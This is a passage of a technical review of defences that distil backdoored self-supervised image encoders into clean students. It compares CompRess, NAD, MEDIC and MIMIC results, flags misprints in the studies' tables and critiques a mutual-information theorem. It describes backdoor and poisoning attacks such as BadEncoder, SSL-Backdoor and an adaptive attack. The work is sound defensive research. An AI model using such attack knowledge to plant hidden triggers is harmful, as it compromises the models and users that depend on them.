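This is a good reason to fine-tune the teacher before distillation. Fine-tuning on images with such traces lowered the example's trigger weight from 5 to 0.64. After 10,000 steps of imitating that repaired teacher, a fresh student has a trigger weight of about 0.56, while a student that starts as a copy of the backdoored encoder still has about 1.2, nearly twice the teacher's. The exact numbers mean little, but their order matches some of the experiments.

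The argument also assumes that the clean set contains no poisoned images. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) showed that poisoned distillation images can give a student classifier a backdoor even when its teacher has none.

### An early test on poisoned encoders

Saha and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence in the same paper that introduced SSL-Backdoor. They expected the student not to associate the trigger with the target class because it would never see the trigger.

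They used CompRess, a distillation method for self-supervised networks, which they preferred to direct matching of feature vectors because it performs better. CompRess compares an image with a random set of other images, called anchors, and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities. For anchors $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the teacher's similarities to image $x$ become probabilities:

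$$p_T(j\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f_T(x)^{\mathsf T}f_T(a_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(f_T(x)^{\mathsf T}f_T(a_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The student's probabilities $p_S$ come from the same formula with $f_S(x)$ in place of $f_T(x)$. In the version that Saha and colleagues used, the anchors' features always come from the teacher. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

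$$L=\sum_j p_T(j\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(j\mid x)}{p_S(j\mid x)}$$

If the teacher places a picture of a terrier close to three dog anchors and far from a lorry anchor, the student has to do the same.

The teachers were encoders trained with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. Saha and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images, twice the rate in their main experiments, reasoning that a defence that stops a strong attack should also stop weaker ones. They then distilled on clean subsets of 25%, 10% and 5% of the dataset (roughly 32,500, 13,000 and 6,500 images). They don't state the student's architecture or starting weights, although their argument makes most sense for a fresh network. The table gives their averages, again with false positives in place of an attack success rate.

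| Encoder | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | False positives without trigger | False positives with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 50.1% | 31.8% | 26.2 | 1,683.2 |
| Distilled, 25% clean data | 44.6% | 42.0% | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| Distilled, 10% clean data | 38.3% | 35.7% | 40.5 | 44.8 |
| Distilled, 5% clean data | 32.1% | 29.4% | 41.0 | 53.7 |

The test set has 5,000 images, 50 from each class, so 4,950 of them could become false positives. The attack success rate, which is the share of those 4,950 that did, fell from about 34% to 0.8% with the largest clean set and 1.1% with the smallest.

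The backdoor probably doesn't cause most of the remaining false positives. With 25% clean data, the student's classifier produced 34.5 false positives without the trigger and only 3.4 more with it. Even with 5% clean data, the trigger added fewer than 13.

Accuracy on triggered images is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, which in the fine-tuning experiments could have meant that the classifier now assigned those images to some other wrong class. The trigger lowered the distilled encoders' accuracy by 2.6 or 2.7 points, no more than the drop of about 2.9 points on encoders that had never been poisoned. The drop on clean encoders presumably occurs because the patch covers part of the picture.

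However, accuracy fell by 5.5 points with 25% clean data, 11.8 with 10% and 18.0 with 5%. Saha and colleagues had assumed that a small clean set wouldn't reduce accuracy, and they list this sensitivity to the amount of clean data as a limitation. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports the same trade-off for a newer poisoning attack. With the same three fractions of clean data, CompRess reduced the attack success rate to below 1%, but clean accuracy fell significantly.

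### Matching attention maps

A student can also imitate the teacher's internal responses. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) designed one such method, *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD), for classifiers trained with labels. NAD trains the student to respond most strongly to the same parts of an image as the teacher.

NAD first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images, then uses this copy as the teacher. The student is the original backdoored network. Starting from its weights preserves more of the network's abilities than starting from random weights, but the student also begins with the whole backdoor.

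A layer of an image network outputs a stack of $C$ grids, called channels. Each channel records how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. NAD squares the values and adds them up across channels, which gives a single grid called an attention map:

$$A(F)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}|F_c|^2$$

The attention loss compares the student's and teacher's maps at several layers $l$:

$$L_{\text{att}}=\sum_l\left\lVert\frac{A(F_T^l)}{\lVert A(F_T^l)\rVert_2}-\frac{A(F_S^l)}{\lVert A(F_S^l)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

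Squaring gives more weight to strong responses. Dividing each map by its length removes its overall strength, so the loss depends only on how the response is distributed across the image.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels and only two positions, the corner and the centre of a photograph, and a bright window in the corner resembles the trigger. The student's channels respond with 3 and 4 in the corner and with 1 and 2 in the centre, so its attention map is $(25, 5)$. The teacher's respond with 0 and 1 in the corner and with 1 and 2 in the centre, so its map is $(1, 5)$. Dividing each map by its length gives about $(0.98, 0.20)$ for the student and $(0.20, 0.98)$ for the teacher, and the loss is about 1.11. Training reduces the loss by weakening the student's response to the corner relative to the centre. If nothing in the photograph resembled the trigger, the two maps might already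 agree, and this loss would not weaken the backdoor.

The full training loss adds $\beta L_{\text{att}}$ to the usual classification loss, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the imitation. Li, Lyu and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks on classifiers, using 5% of the training data as the clean set and making ten passes over it. The average attack success rate fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% after plain fine-tuning and 25.59% after mode connectivity repair. Accuracy fell by about 2.7 points, slightly less than with fine-tuning.

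They suggest that fine-tuning partly succeeds because random cropping with padding leaves black edges on clean training images. These edges may resemble the black-and-white trigger of BadNets, one of the six attacks, so the network could unlearn its response to the trigger without training on the trigger itself. This explanation fits the overlap argument.

A real defender may get worse results than these, because Li, Lyu and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack was used. NAD also relies on labels to keep the student accurate. A defender repairing an encoder without labels has to use the teacher's features or a contrastive loss instead.

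Bie and colleagues (2024) adapted NAD to self-supervised encoders. *SSLDefender*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the method fine-tunes the encoder and then distils attention, and that it was highly effective against BadEncoder in non-targeted scenarios, where the attacker doesn't aim for a particular class. Zhang and colleagues object that the rest of the evaluation relied mostly on attacks designed for supervised learning. Because Bie and colleagues released no code, Zhang and colleagues built their own version from the description of NAD. There is therefore little direct evidence of how well the method works against the targeted attacks that most encoder research examines.

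### Four teachers and three students

Han and colleagues provide much more evidence in their distillation study, which varies the teacher, the student and the loss. The attacks and downstream tasks are the same as in their fine-tuning experiments. The encoders are ResNet-18s (a common 18-layer network) trained on CIFAR10 with SimCLR, and the clean set has 2,500 images.

The four teachers are copies of the backdoored encoder after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP or MOTH, a method that reconstructs a trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it. The three students have the same architecture but different starting weights:

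- **Backdoored student:** the suspect encoder itself, as in NAD.
- **Random student:** a network with random weights.
- **Warmed-up student:** a network that starts with random weights and first goes through contrastive training on the clean set.

All three learn with NAD's attention loss. The next table gives averages calculated from the study's individual results, over both attacks and all three tasks. Without repair, the attack success rate averaged 80.59% and accuracy averaged 74.38%.

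| Student | Attack success, all four teachers | Accuracy points lost, all four teachers | Attack success, fine-tuned teacher | Accuracy points lost, fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 19.5% | 6.2 | 18.4% | 4.2 |
| Random | 12.8% | 11.0 | 11.7% | 4.5 |
| Warmed-up | 13.2% | 5.8 | 12.1% | 4.9 |

Han and colleagues recommend combining the fine-tuned teacher with the warmed-up student. This combination reduces attack success from 80.59% to 12.07% and lowers accuracy by about 4.9 points. The student also does better than its teacher, which had an average attack success of 17.76% and lost about 5.5 points of accuracy.

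The study's abstract gives a different result, a reduction from 80.87% to 27.51% with an accuracy loss of 6.35 points. The 80.87% averages both attacks and includes the misprinted BadEncoder average of 99.73% mentioned earlier. The 27.51% covers only BadEncoder and comes from the backdoored student instead of the recommended one. A consistent comparison for the backdoored student with the fine-tuned teacher would be 99.17% to 27.51% for BadEncoder, or 80.59% to 18.4% averaged over both attacks.

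Han and colleagues also misreport the random student's average accuracy loss as 6.05 points, when their individual results give 11.05. The corrected average over all four teachers makes warming up the student look much more valuable. But with the fine-tuned teacher, which they recommend, the random student does slightly better on both measures, so their results don't show that warming up helps overall.

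The results for individual tasks show why the averages are so close. Each cell below gives the clean accuracy and then the attack success rate with the fine-tuned teacher, both in per cent.

| Attack and task | No repair | Backdoored student | Random student | Warmed-up student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, GTSRB | 82.27 / 98.64 | 76.82 / 6.44 | 70.64 / 5.63 | 75.36 / 5.06 |
| BadEncoder, SVHN | 69.32 / 99.14 | 59.98 / 51.71 | 70.93 / 34.95 | 63.92 / 28.53 |
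| BadEncoder, STL10 | 76.18 / 99.73 | 71.92 / 24.37 | 69.10 / 11.88 | 67.16 / 12.23 |
| SSL-Backdoor, GTSRB | 78.96 / 66.12 | 77.17 / 3.38 | 68.21 / 3.68 | 77.49 / 2.09 |
| SSL-Backdoor, SVHN | 66.54 / 81.97 | 63.51 / 10.80 | 71.74 / 3.31 | 65.86 / 13.12 |
| SSL-Backdoor, STL10 | 72.99 / 37.94 | 71.37 / 13.80 | 68.56 / 10.70 | 67.27 / 11.41 |

Warming up the student raised accuracy on traffic signs by about 5 and 9 points but lowered it on digits by about 7 and 6. The random student was more accurate on digits than the unrepaired encoder, possibly because the student's features are less specialised for the animals and vehicles in CIFAR10, though the study doesn't test this. A defender who cared mainly about traffic signs would have good reason to warm up the student, but one who didn't know the downstream task would have little basis for choosing.

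The attack success rates of the random and warmed-up students are close to those of clean encoders. Compared with the clean encoder that Jia and colleagues measured, the warmed-up student's attack success rate after BadEncoder is about two points higher on traffic signs and STL10 and nine points lower on digits. Its average is 15.27%, compared with 16.90% for the clean encoder. By this measure, little or nothing of the backdoor remains. Saha and colleagues' results are more convincing, though, because they include accuracy on triggered images, which this study doesn't report.

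The backdoored student retains more of the backdoor. Against BadEncoder, its attack success rate was higher than its fine-tuned teacher's on all three tasks, averaging 27.51% compared with 21.60%. In the two-feature example, too, a student that starts with the full backdoor ends up with more of it than its repaired teacher. Han and colleagues similarly explain that backdoor neurons stay dormant on clean images, which makes them hard to align with the teacher's. Against SSL-Backdoor, however, the backdoored student had a lower attack success rate than its teacher, 9.33% compared with 13.91%, so the starting weights don't fully explain the results.

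### Is the recommended teacher the best one?

Han and colleagues chose the fine-tuned teacher mainly because it performed best by itself, but the results were less clear after distillation. With a warmed-up student, the fine-pruned teacher gave an average attack success rate of 10.4% and an accuracy loss of 4.6 points, both slightly better than with the fine-tuned teacher.

That advantage may come from a misprint. For BadEncoder on STL10, the fine-pruned teacher's student has an attack success rate of 1.81%, while every other student trained with this loss has at least 10.7%. The study's formula includes images that already belong to the target class, truck, which make up 800 of STL10's 8,000 test images. A rate of 1.81% would mean that the classifier labelled at most 145 triggered images as trucks. Either the trigger stopped it from recognising most of the real trucks, or the figure is wrong.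 If the figure should be 11.81%, for example, the two teachers' average attack success rates are almost identical.

The choice of teacher matters most for randomly initialized students. After the BadEncoder attack, such a student reached 70.64% accuracy on traffic signs with the fine-tuned teacher, but only 32.68% with the fine-pruned teacher, 45.24% with the ANP teacher and 19.46% with the MOTH teacher. A student with no previous training gets all its features from the teacher, so its accuracy drops when pruning or unlearning has damaged them. These three low results account for most of the random student's 11-point average loss.

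The tables also contain three exact repetitions that are unlikely to be coincidences. For example, the warmed-up student of the fine-tuned teacher and the backdoored student of the fine-pruned teacher are both listed with an accuracy of 75.36% and an attack success rate of 5.06% on GTSRB. The random student's 70.64% and 5.63% on GTSRB are also repeated. Some of these entries are probably copying errors, so a difference of a point or less between students is weak evidence that one is better.

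### Six ways to measure imitation

Using the fine-tuned teacher and warmed-up student, Han and colleagues then compared six distillation losses. They group the losses by whether each matches final features, attention or layer-by-layer outputs. ATD is the attention loss used in NAD. The averages again cover both attacks and all three tasks.

| Loss | Type | Attack success | Accuracy points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
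| FitNets | Feature | 13.9% | 4.9 |
| CC | Feature | 15.8% | 9.6 |
| ATD | Attention | 12.1% | 4.9 |
| AFD | Attention | 11.2% | 25.2 |
| SP | Layer | 14.3% | 11.6 |
| KD | Layer | 17.3% | 10.0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that attention-based losses work best. This is reasonable for ATD, but AFD has the lowest attack success rate only because it ruins the encoder. In one case, AFD left the classifier with 12.88% accuracy on traffic signs and an attack success rate of 0.20%. A classifier that recognises almost nothing also rarely picks the target class. Han and colleagues attribute AFD's failure to its reliance on a few highly active neurons, some of which may belong to the backdoor.

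The study also combines the two measurements into a balanced score, with accuracy and attack success rate written as fractions:

$$\mathrm{BS}=0.5\cdot\mathrm{ACC}+0.5\cdot\log_2(2-\mathrm{ASR})$$

The score is 1 for a perfect encoder and 0 for one with no accuracy and a fully successful attack. It doesn't penalise useless encoders very heavily. The AFD encoder, with 12.88% accuracy, would score 0.56, higher than the 0.39 for the unrepaired BadEncoder encoders, which average 75.92% accuracy. Reporting accuracy and attack success separately is more informative.

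FitNets performed almost as well as ATD, with practically the same loss of accuracy and an average attack success rate within two points. FitNets did better on digits after the BadEncoder attack, and ATD did better on STL10. Simple feature matching may therefore work about as well as matching attention maps, especially since the results vary so much with the length of training.

### Training time, clean data and architecture

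An earlier version of the distillation study, *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024), varied the number of passes over the clean set from 100 to 1,000. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points on every task. Attack success varied by 1.7 points on GTSRB and 5.8 on STL10, but on SVHN it ranged from 22.86% to 41.01%. A change that large in one of six results would shift their average by three points, more than the difference between ATD and FitNets. The tables give one result per setting and no measure of how much repeated runs differ.

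They settled on 500 passes over 2,500 clean images, or 1.25 million image presentations. That is a twelfth of the 15 million in the encoder's original 300 passes over CIFAR10. The fine-tuning and warm-up add to this, but distillation still takes much less compute than retraining at this scale.

The amount of clean data affected accuracy more consistently than it affected attack success. When the clean set grew from 1% to 6% of the training data, accuracy on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB rose from 66.2% to 74.33%. Accuracy also rose on STL10 but fell on SVHN, which Han and colleagues attribute to noise in that dataset. Attack success was lowest with 1% clean data on STL10, 4% on GTSRB and 5% on SVHN, which suggests that a larger clean set has no clear benefit against the attack. Saha and colleagues similarly found that using less clean data greatly reduced accuracy but only slightly increased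 attack success.

Han and colleagues repeated the procedure for further rounds, fine-tuning the distilled student to make a new teacher and then training the student again, but this didn't help. On traffic signs, accuracy stayed around 75%, and attack success stayed near 5% or rose by up to five points. They suspect that repeated fine-tuning on the same few images makes the teacher overfit.

Distillation should also outperform an encoder trained only on the clean set, since such an encoder has no backdoor either. The warmed-up student is an encoder of this kind before distillation begins, but the study's tables don't include its accuracy at that point. It therefore isn't clear how many of the final 69.5 points of average accuracy come from the teacher.

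The current version of the distillation study also tests larger networks and other pretraining methods on STL10. Its ResNet-18 results match those of the backdoored student with the fine-tuned teacher, so all of these tests probably use that weaker setting.

| Encoder | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, distilled | Attack success, no repair | Attack success, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SimCLR | 77.78% | 71.92% | 99.76% | 24.37% |
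| ResNet-34, SimCLR | 77.41% | 70.36% | 99.86% | 10.05% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 77.71% | 72.41% | 99.99% | 12.27% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 72.85% | 70.70% | 99.98% | 26.83% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 75.63% | 73.42% | 99.98% | 22.95% |

The pretraining method made little difference to the remaining attack success, but accuracy fell by nearly six points with SimCLR and only about two with MoCo v2 and BYOL. In the larger networks, attack success was close to the 10% expected of a clean encoder on this task, even though their students probably started from backdoored weights. Han and colleagues suggest this is because deeper networks have more layers at which the attention loss can act. But all three ResNets have the same four groups of layers, so this explanation works only if the loss compares attention maps within the groups as well as at the end of each.

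## Does weighting the layers by mutual information make distillation safer?

NAD's attention loss compares the student and teacher at several layers and weights them equally. If some layers hold more of the encoder's useful behaviour than others, a defender might do better by copying those layers most closely. Han and colleagues try this with MIMIC, a method that weights the layers by mutual information. On average, MIMIC had the lowest attack success and the highest accuracy of the eight repairs they tested, but there is little evidence that mutual information is the reason.

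### Estimating mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For two quantities $X$ and $Z$ it is

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, which measures how uncertain its value is, and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after we learn $Z$. If $X$ is the class of a photograph and there are ten equally common classes, its entropy is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the feature vector $Z$ determines the class exactly, the mutual information is also 2.30 nats. If $Z$ always leaves two equally likely classes, it is $\ln 10-\ln 2$, or about 1.61 nats. If $Z$ is unrelated to the class, it is zero.

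Calculating this exactly requires the probability of every combination of values, which nobody has for the layers of an image network. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced MINE, which trains a small network to estimate mutual information from samples. MINE relies on the fact that mutual information is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between matched pairs, in which $x$ and $z$ come from the same image, and mismatched pairs, in which they come from different images. The small network $T$ takes a pair and outputs a number. Whatever $T$ is,

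$$I(X;Z)\;\ge\;\mathrm{mean}_{\text{matched}}\,T(x,z)\;-\;\ln\,\mathrm{mean}_{\text{mismatched}}\,e^{T(x,z)}$$

MINE trains $T$ to maximize the right-hand side and uses the result as its estimate. For example, suppose there are two equally common classes and $z$ determines the class. The class and $z$ agree in every matched pair but in only half the mismatched ones. If $T$ outputs $c$ when they agree and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side is $c-\ln\frac{e^c+1}{2}$. This is 0 at $c=0$, 0.57 at $c=2$ and 0.69 at $c=5$, and it approaches the true value, $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, as $c$ grows. A poorly trained $T$ gives an estimate that is too low.

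Belghazi and colleagues tested MINE on Gaussian variables. Its estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true values for pairs of single variables, and clearly better than an older method's for 20-dimensional variables. A layer of an image network can have far more than 20 dimensions, with outputs of tens of thousands of numbers.

### How MIMIC trains its student

MIMIC uses these estimates to decide how closely the student should imitate each layer:

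1. For each layer $l$ of the suspect encoder, train a new MINE network on the clean set, pairing the layer's outputs with the encoder's final features. Record the estimate $m_l$.
2. Convert the estimates into layer weights:

$$\beta_l=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\,\frac{m_l-\bar m}{\sigma(m)}$$

3. Create a student with the same architecture and random weights.
4. Train the student on the clean set, with the suspect encoder as its teacher.

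In the formula, $\bar m$ is the average of the estimates, $\sigma(m)$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. With $\alpha_0=1$ and $\alpha_1=0.5$, four layers with estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 6 nats get weights of about 0.47, 0.73, 1.00 and 1.80. Estimates of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.05 would give the same weights, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Tiny differences between layers, including random errors, therefore affect the student as much as large ones.

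The student's training loss has three terms:

$$L=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$$

$L_0$ is the cosine distance between the student's and teacher's final features, which is small when the two vectors point in the same direction. $L_1$ is the ordinary contrastive loss, calculated for the student alone. $L_2$ is NAD's attention loss with each layer's term multiplied by $\beta_l$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms. Han and colleagues found that MIMIC removed the backdoor effectively with $\lambda_1$ above 0.4 and $\lambda_2$ above 1,000.

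MIMIC uses the backdoored encoder as its teacher, without the fine-tuning that the distillation study recommends, so keeping the backdoor out of the student depends on MIMIC's losses.

### Choosing neurons instead of layers

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MEDIC*, had already repaired classifiers by copying them into randomly initialised networks. Their method, also called MEDIC, copies the outputs of individual neurons. Because the two networks have the same architecture, each neuron in the original has a counterpart in the copy. Xu and colleagues warn that a faithful copy would probably include the backdoor, so MEDIC copies a neuron's output only to the extent that the neuron matters for the image at hand:

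$$L_{\text{clone}}=\mathrm{mean}_x\sum_i w_i(x)\left(\frac{f_i(x)-f'_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

$f_i(x)$ and $f'_i(x)$ are the outputs of neuron $i$ in the original and the copy, and $\sigma_i$ is the neuron's usual spread. The weight $w_i(x)$ combines two scores between 0 and 1. The first is high when the neuron's output is far from its average, and the second when a change in that output would strongly affect the classification loss. MEDIC takes the square root of the product of the scores, so scores of 0.4 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.2, and a neuron that scores zero on either has zero weight.

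A neuron can serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification. MEDIC copies such a neuron's behaviour on clean images whose classification depends on it, and ignores the neuron on other images. MIMIC's weights are much coarser, since each one applies to a whole layer and stays the same for every image.

Xu and colleagues tested MEDIC on classifiers in nine attack scenarios. It reduced the attack success rate to about 8% on average and lowered accuracy by about two points. Without the importance weights, the average attack success rate was 36%.

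The second score depends on a classification loss, which requires labels. Someone defending an encoder has no labels, so the version Han and colleagues adapted for their experiments must differ from the method Xu and colleagues designed.

### Results on backdoored encoders

Han and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on either CIFAR10 or STL10 and tested each on three downstream tasks. Every repair used the same 2,000 clean images. The triggers were white 10-by-10-pixel squares. For SSL-Backdoor, they poisoned more than half the images of the target class to make the attack likely to work. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

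| Attack | Encoder and task | No repair | MEDIC | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | CIFAR10, GTSRB | 83.37 / 99.09 | 73.15 / 5.77 | 81.33 / 1.36 |
| BadEncoder | CIFAR10, SVHN | 68.71 / 99.02 | 57.05 / 33.64 | 75.32 / 12.31 |
| BadEncoder | CIFAR10, STL10 | 75.98 / 99.73 | 60.72 / 9.86 | 72.22 / 8.86 |
| BadEncoder | STL10, GTSRB | 79.54 / 91.24 | 74.39 / 1.42 | 76.71 / 0.75 |
| BadEncoder | STL10, SVHN | 63.29 / 99.93 | 54.77 / 24.54 | 70.75 / 18.05 |
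| BadEncoder | STL10, CIFAR10 | 86.91 / 97.03 | 74.62 / 8.48 | 84.31 / 7.51 |
| BadEncoder | Average | 76.30 / 97.67 | 65.79 / 13.95 | 76.77 / 8.14 |
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR10, GTSRB | 80.09 / 67.72 | 74.88 / 6.63 | 76.86 / 3.19 |
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR10, SVHN | 66.08 / 80.03 | 57.06 / 12.53 | 69.96 / 12.14 |
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR10, STL10 | 73.48 / 36.84 | 61.05 / 11.42 | 75.12 / 10.35 |
| SSL-Backdoor | STL10, GTSRB | 78.12 / 39.13 | 75.56 / 5.40 | 78.41 / 5.23 |
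| SSL-Backdoor | STL10, SVHN | 58.73 / 60.33 | 54.05 / 15.60 | 64.80 / 16.22 |
| SSL-Backdoor | STL10, CIFAR10 | 81.03 / 20.07 | 75.08 / 11.86 | 81.61 / 11.96 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Average | 72.92 / 50.68 | 66.28 / 10.57 | 74.46 / 9.84 |

On encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, MIMIC cut the average attack success rate to less than half of NAD's 18.69%. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of unexplained gains on SVHN. On the other four BadEncoder combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points, a small loss for a student that starts from random weights.

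MIMIC's advantage over MEDIC is mostly in accuracy, which is 11 points higher after BadEncoder and 8 points higher after SSL-Backdoor. Attack success differs by less than a point for SSL-Backdoor and by nearly six points for BadEncoder, but leaving out SVHN reduces the BadEncoder gap to under two points (4.6% against 6.4%). MEDIC's 33.64% attack success on SVHN isn't clearly a failure, because Jia and colleagues measured a higher rate for a clean encoder. Both methods seem to have removed most of the backdoor.

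MIMIC's own result on the same SVHN task, 12.31%, is oddly low. If the target was again the digit one, which makes up about a fifth of the test images, a rate this low over all the images would mean that the classifier failed to recognise many images of that digit when the trigger was present. Alternatively, Han and colleagues may have left images of the target class out of the count. Then a clean encoder's rate would also be lower, and the backdoor might account for some of the remaining 8.86% on STL10.

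Han and colleagues also applied MIMIC to ordinary classifiers attacked with BadNets, testing three triggers. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0.01% and 5.77%, but accuracy fell by about six points with each trigger. They attribute this loss to the student's random starting weights. The student for an encoder also starts from random weights, so this doesn't explain why the encoders lost so much less accuracy.

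### A fresh student can inherit the backdoor

Han and colleagues justify using a fresh student by arguing that backdoor neurons stay inactive on clean images. They support this with heat maps showing where a clean encoder and a backdoored encoder respond to a clean image.

One of their own experiments shows otherwise. They trained a student to match the teacher's features using only $L_0$ and $L_1$, without the attention loss. With an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10 and traffic sign classification as the downstream task, the attack still succeeded 69.04% of the time. The attack was probably BadEncoder, because the SSL-Backdoor encoder's success rate on this task was only 67.72% before any repair.

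This student started with random weights and trained only on clean images. Nothing in contrastive training on those images would connect a white square with the attacker's target, so the student almost certainly learned the connection from the teacher's features. The clean images must therefore have resembled the trigger enough for the student to learn the teacher's response to it, as in the two-feature example in the previous section.

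Xu and colleagues' 36% attack success rate without importance weights also supports this, although it comes from classifiers. Saha and colleagues also used unrepaired teachers, but their students kept almost none of the backdoor. Those teachers had much weaker backdoors, and the students matched similarities between images instead of feature vectors. Either difference could explain the better result. Direct feature matching with FitNets also worked fairly well in the distillation study, but the teacher there had been fine-tuned first.

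It isn't obvious why adding the attention loss makes MIMIC so much safer, since it also trains the student to imitate the backdoored teacher. Han and colleagues say that the loss directs the student towards neurons that respond to meaningful content. Alternatively, attention maps may carry less of the backdoor. They record where a layer responds but not which channels respond, so a student can match them without reproducing the teacher's features exactly. With $\lambda_2$ above 1,000, the attention loss may also outweigh the feature matching that transfers the backdoor.

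The 69.04% result doesn't isolate the effect of mutual information, because the layer weights affect only the attention loss, and removing that loss removes them too. Han and colleagues also removed the weighting alone and report that attack success rose, which is the best evidence for weighting the layers. However, they didn't compare MIMIC with a simple schedule that gives later layers more weight, so the improvement may not depend on estimating mutual information.

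### The theorem applies to triggered images too

Han and colleagues measured mutual information in a backdoored encoder using clean images and then triggered ones. On clean images, the estimates rose from layer to layer. On triggered images, they stayed near zero, and the gap was largest at the last layer. Han and colleagues conclude that the useful knowledge is mostly in the last layer and offer a theorem in support. If $F^l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $z$ is the final feature vector, then

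$$I(F^0;z)\le I(F^1;z)\le\dots\le I(F^{n-1};z)$$

The proof uses the data processing inequality, which holds that processing data can't add information about where it came from. Each layer sees only the output of the layer before it, so the image, the layers and the final features form a chain. Han and colleagues show that the chain has the same property in reverse. Moving away from the final features, towards the image, can then only lower the mutual information with them. (A ResNet has shortcuts around some layers, so the argument requires treating each block that a shortcut skips as a single step.)

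This proof doesn't require the images to be clean. The same inequalities hold for triggered images, so the theorem applies to the backdoor as well as to useful knowledge.

For a network with fixed weights, the theorem is also weaker than it looks. The final features are completely determined by the output of any layer, because the rest of the network computes them from it. Nobody who knows $F^l$ has any uncertainty left about $z$, so

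$$I(F^l;z)=H(z)-H(z\mid F^l)=H(z)-0=H(z)$$

Every layer has the same mutual information with the final features. Digital images have a finite number of possible pixel values, so $H(z)$ is finite and all the inequalities in the theorem are equalities. For a clean set of 2,000 images with 2,000 different feature vectors, the mutual information is $\ln 2000$, or about 7.6 nats. The differences Han and colleagues measured between layers must therefore come from the estimator.

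*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem with a related quantity, the mutual information between a network's input and each of its layers. In deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions, this quantity is either infinite or a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. Earlier studies had reported that it fell during training, but they rounded the layers' outputs before calculating it. Rounding merges outputs that are close together, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that these studies had measured clustering instead. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that ReLU, the activation function in standard ResNets, behaves slightly differently, but the calculation above holds for any activation function.

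Clustering also explains the low estimates on triggered images. McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the mutual information between two discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either. A successful backdoor gives all triggered images nearly the same features, as Feng and colleagues found. If the features were identical, their entropy would be zero, and so would their mutual information with every layer. They actually differ slightly, but a small network like MINE's may not detect the differences. The near-zero estimates therefore indicate that the attack has made the features nearly identical, but they don't locate the backdoor in any particular layer.

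Han and colleagues' test of an adaptive attack fits this explanation. The attacker added a loss that made clean and triggered images more alike in mutual information, but this weakened the attack, which had a success rate of only 33.29% before any repair. The attack needs triggered images to have almost the same features, while raising their mutual information requires those features to vary.

MIMIC computes its layer weights from mutual information estimated only on clean images, because the defender has no triggered images to compare them with.

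### What the layer estimates might measure

Song and Ermon (2019) observe in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that an estimator that is always wrong by the same factor would still work for many purposes. MIMIC needs only to know how the layers compare, and its estimates may reflect how easily a small network can relate a layer's output to the final features. This should be easier for later layers, which have fewer steps left before the final features and usually output fewer numbers. That could be a sensible basis for weighting the layers, but the weights would depend on the MINE network as well as on the encoder. *CCMI* (2019) describes MINE's estimates as very sensitive to the size of the network, the batch size and the learning rate.

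The small clean set adds to the uncertainty. McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a small sample without making assumptions about the data. With $N$ samples, a bound that holds with 99% confidence for every possible distribution will almost always be below

$$2\ln N+5$$

For 2,000 images, this limit is about 20.2 nats. Their informal argument gives a tighter limit of $\ln N$, or 7.6 nats, for the kind of bound that MINE uses. They also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. MINE can still report higher values, but without that guarantee.

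Random error is a more direct problem for comparing layers. Song and Ermon showed that even with the best possible $T$, the variance of MINE's estimate for large samples is at least about

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

where $I$ is the true mutual information and $n$ is the number of independent mismatched pairs. Keeping the variance down to 0.1 would take at least about 1,500 pairs if the true value were 5 nats, and 220,000 if it were 10. A clean set of 2,000 images contains only 1,000 pairs that share no images. Shuffling the images again produces more pairs, but they aren't independent. Since MIMIC's formula rescales the estimates to a fixed spread, errors of this kind could change the layer weights considerably.

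Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators obey basic rules of mutual information when the data are images. None passed every test. Estimators of MINE's type did worst on additivity, the rule that two independent copies of the data should have twice the mutual information of one. Comparing layers depends more on the data processing rule, where results are better. *DEMI* (2020) repeated the tests on images of handwritten digits and found that every estimator did well on data processing, except that Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, had high variance without clipping, when it uses the same formula as MINE.

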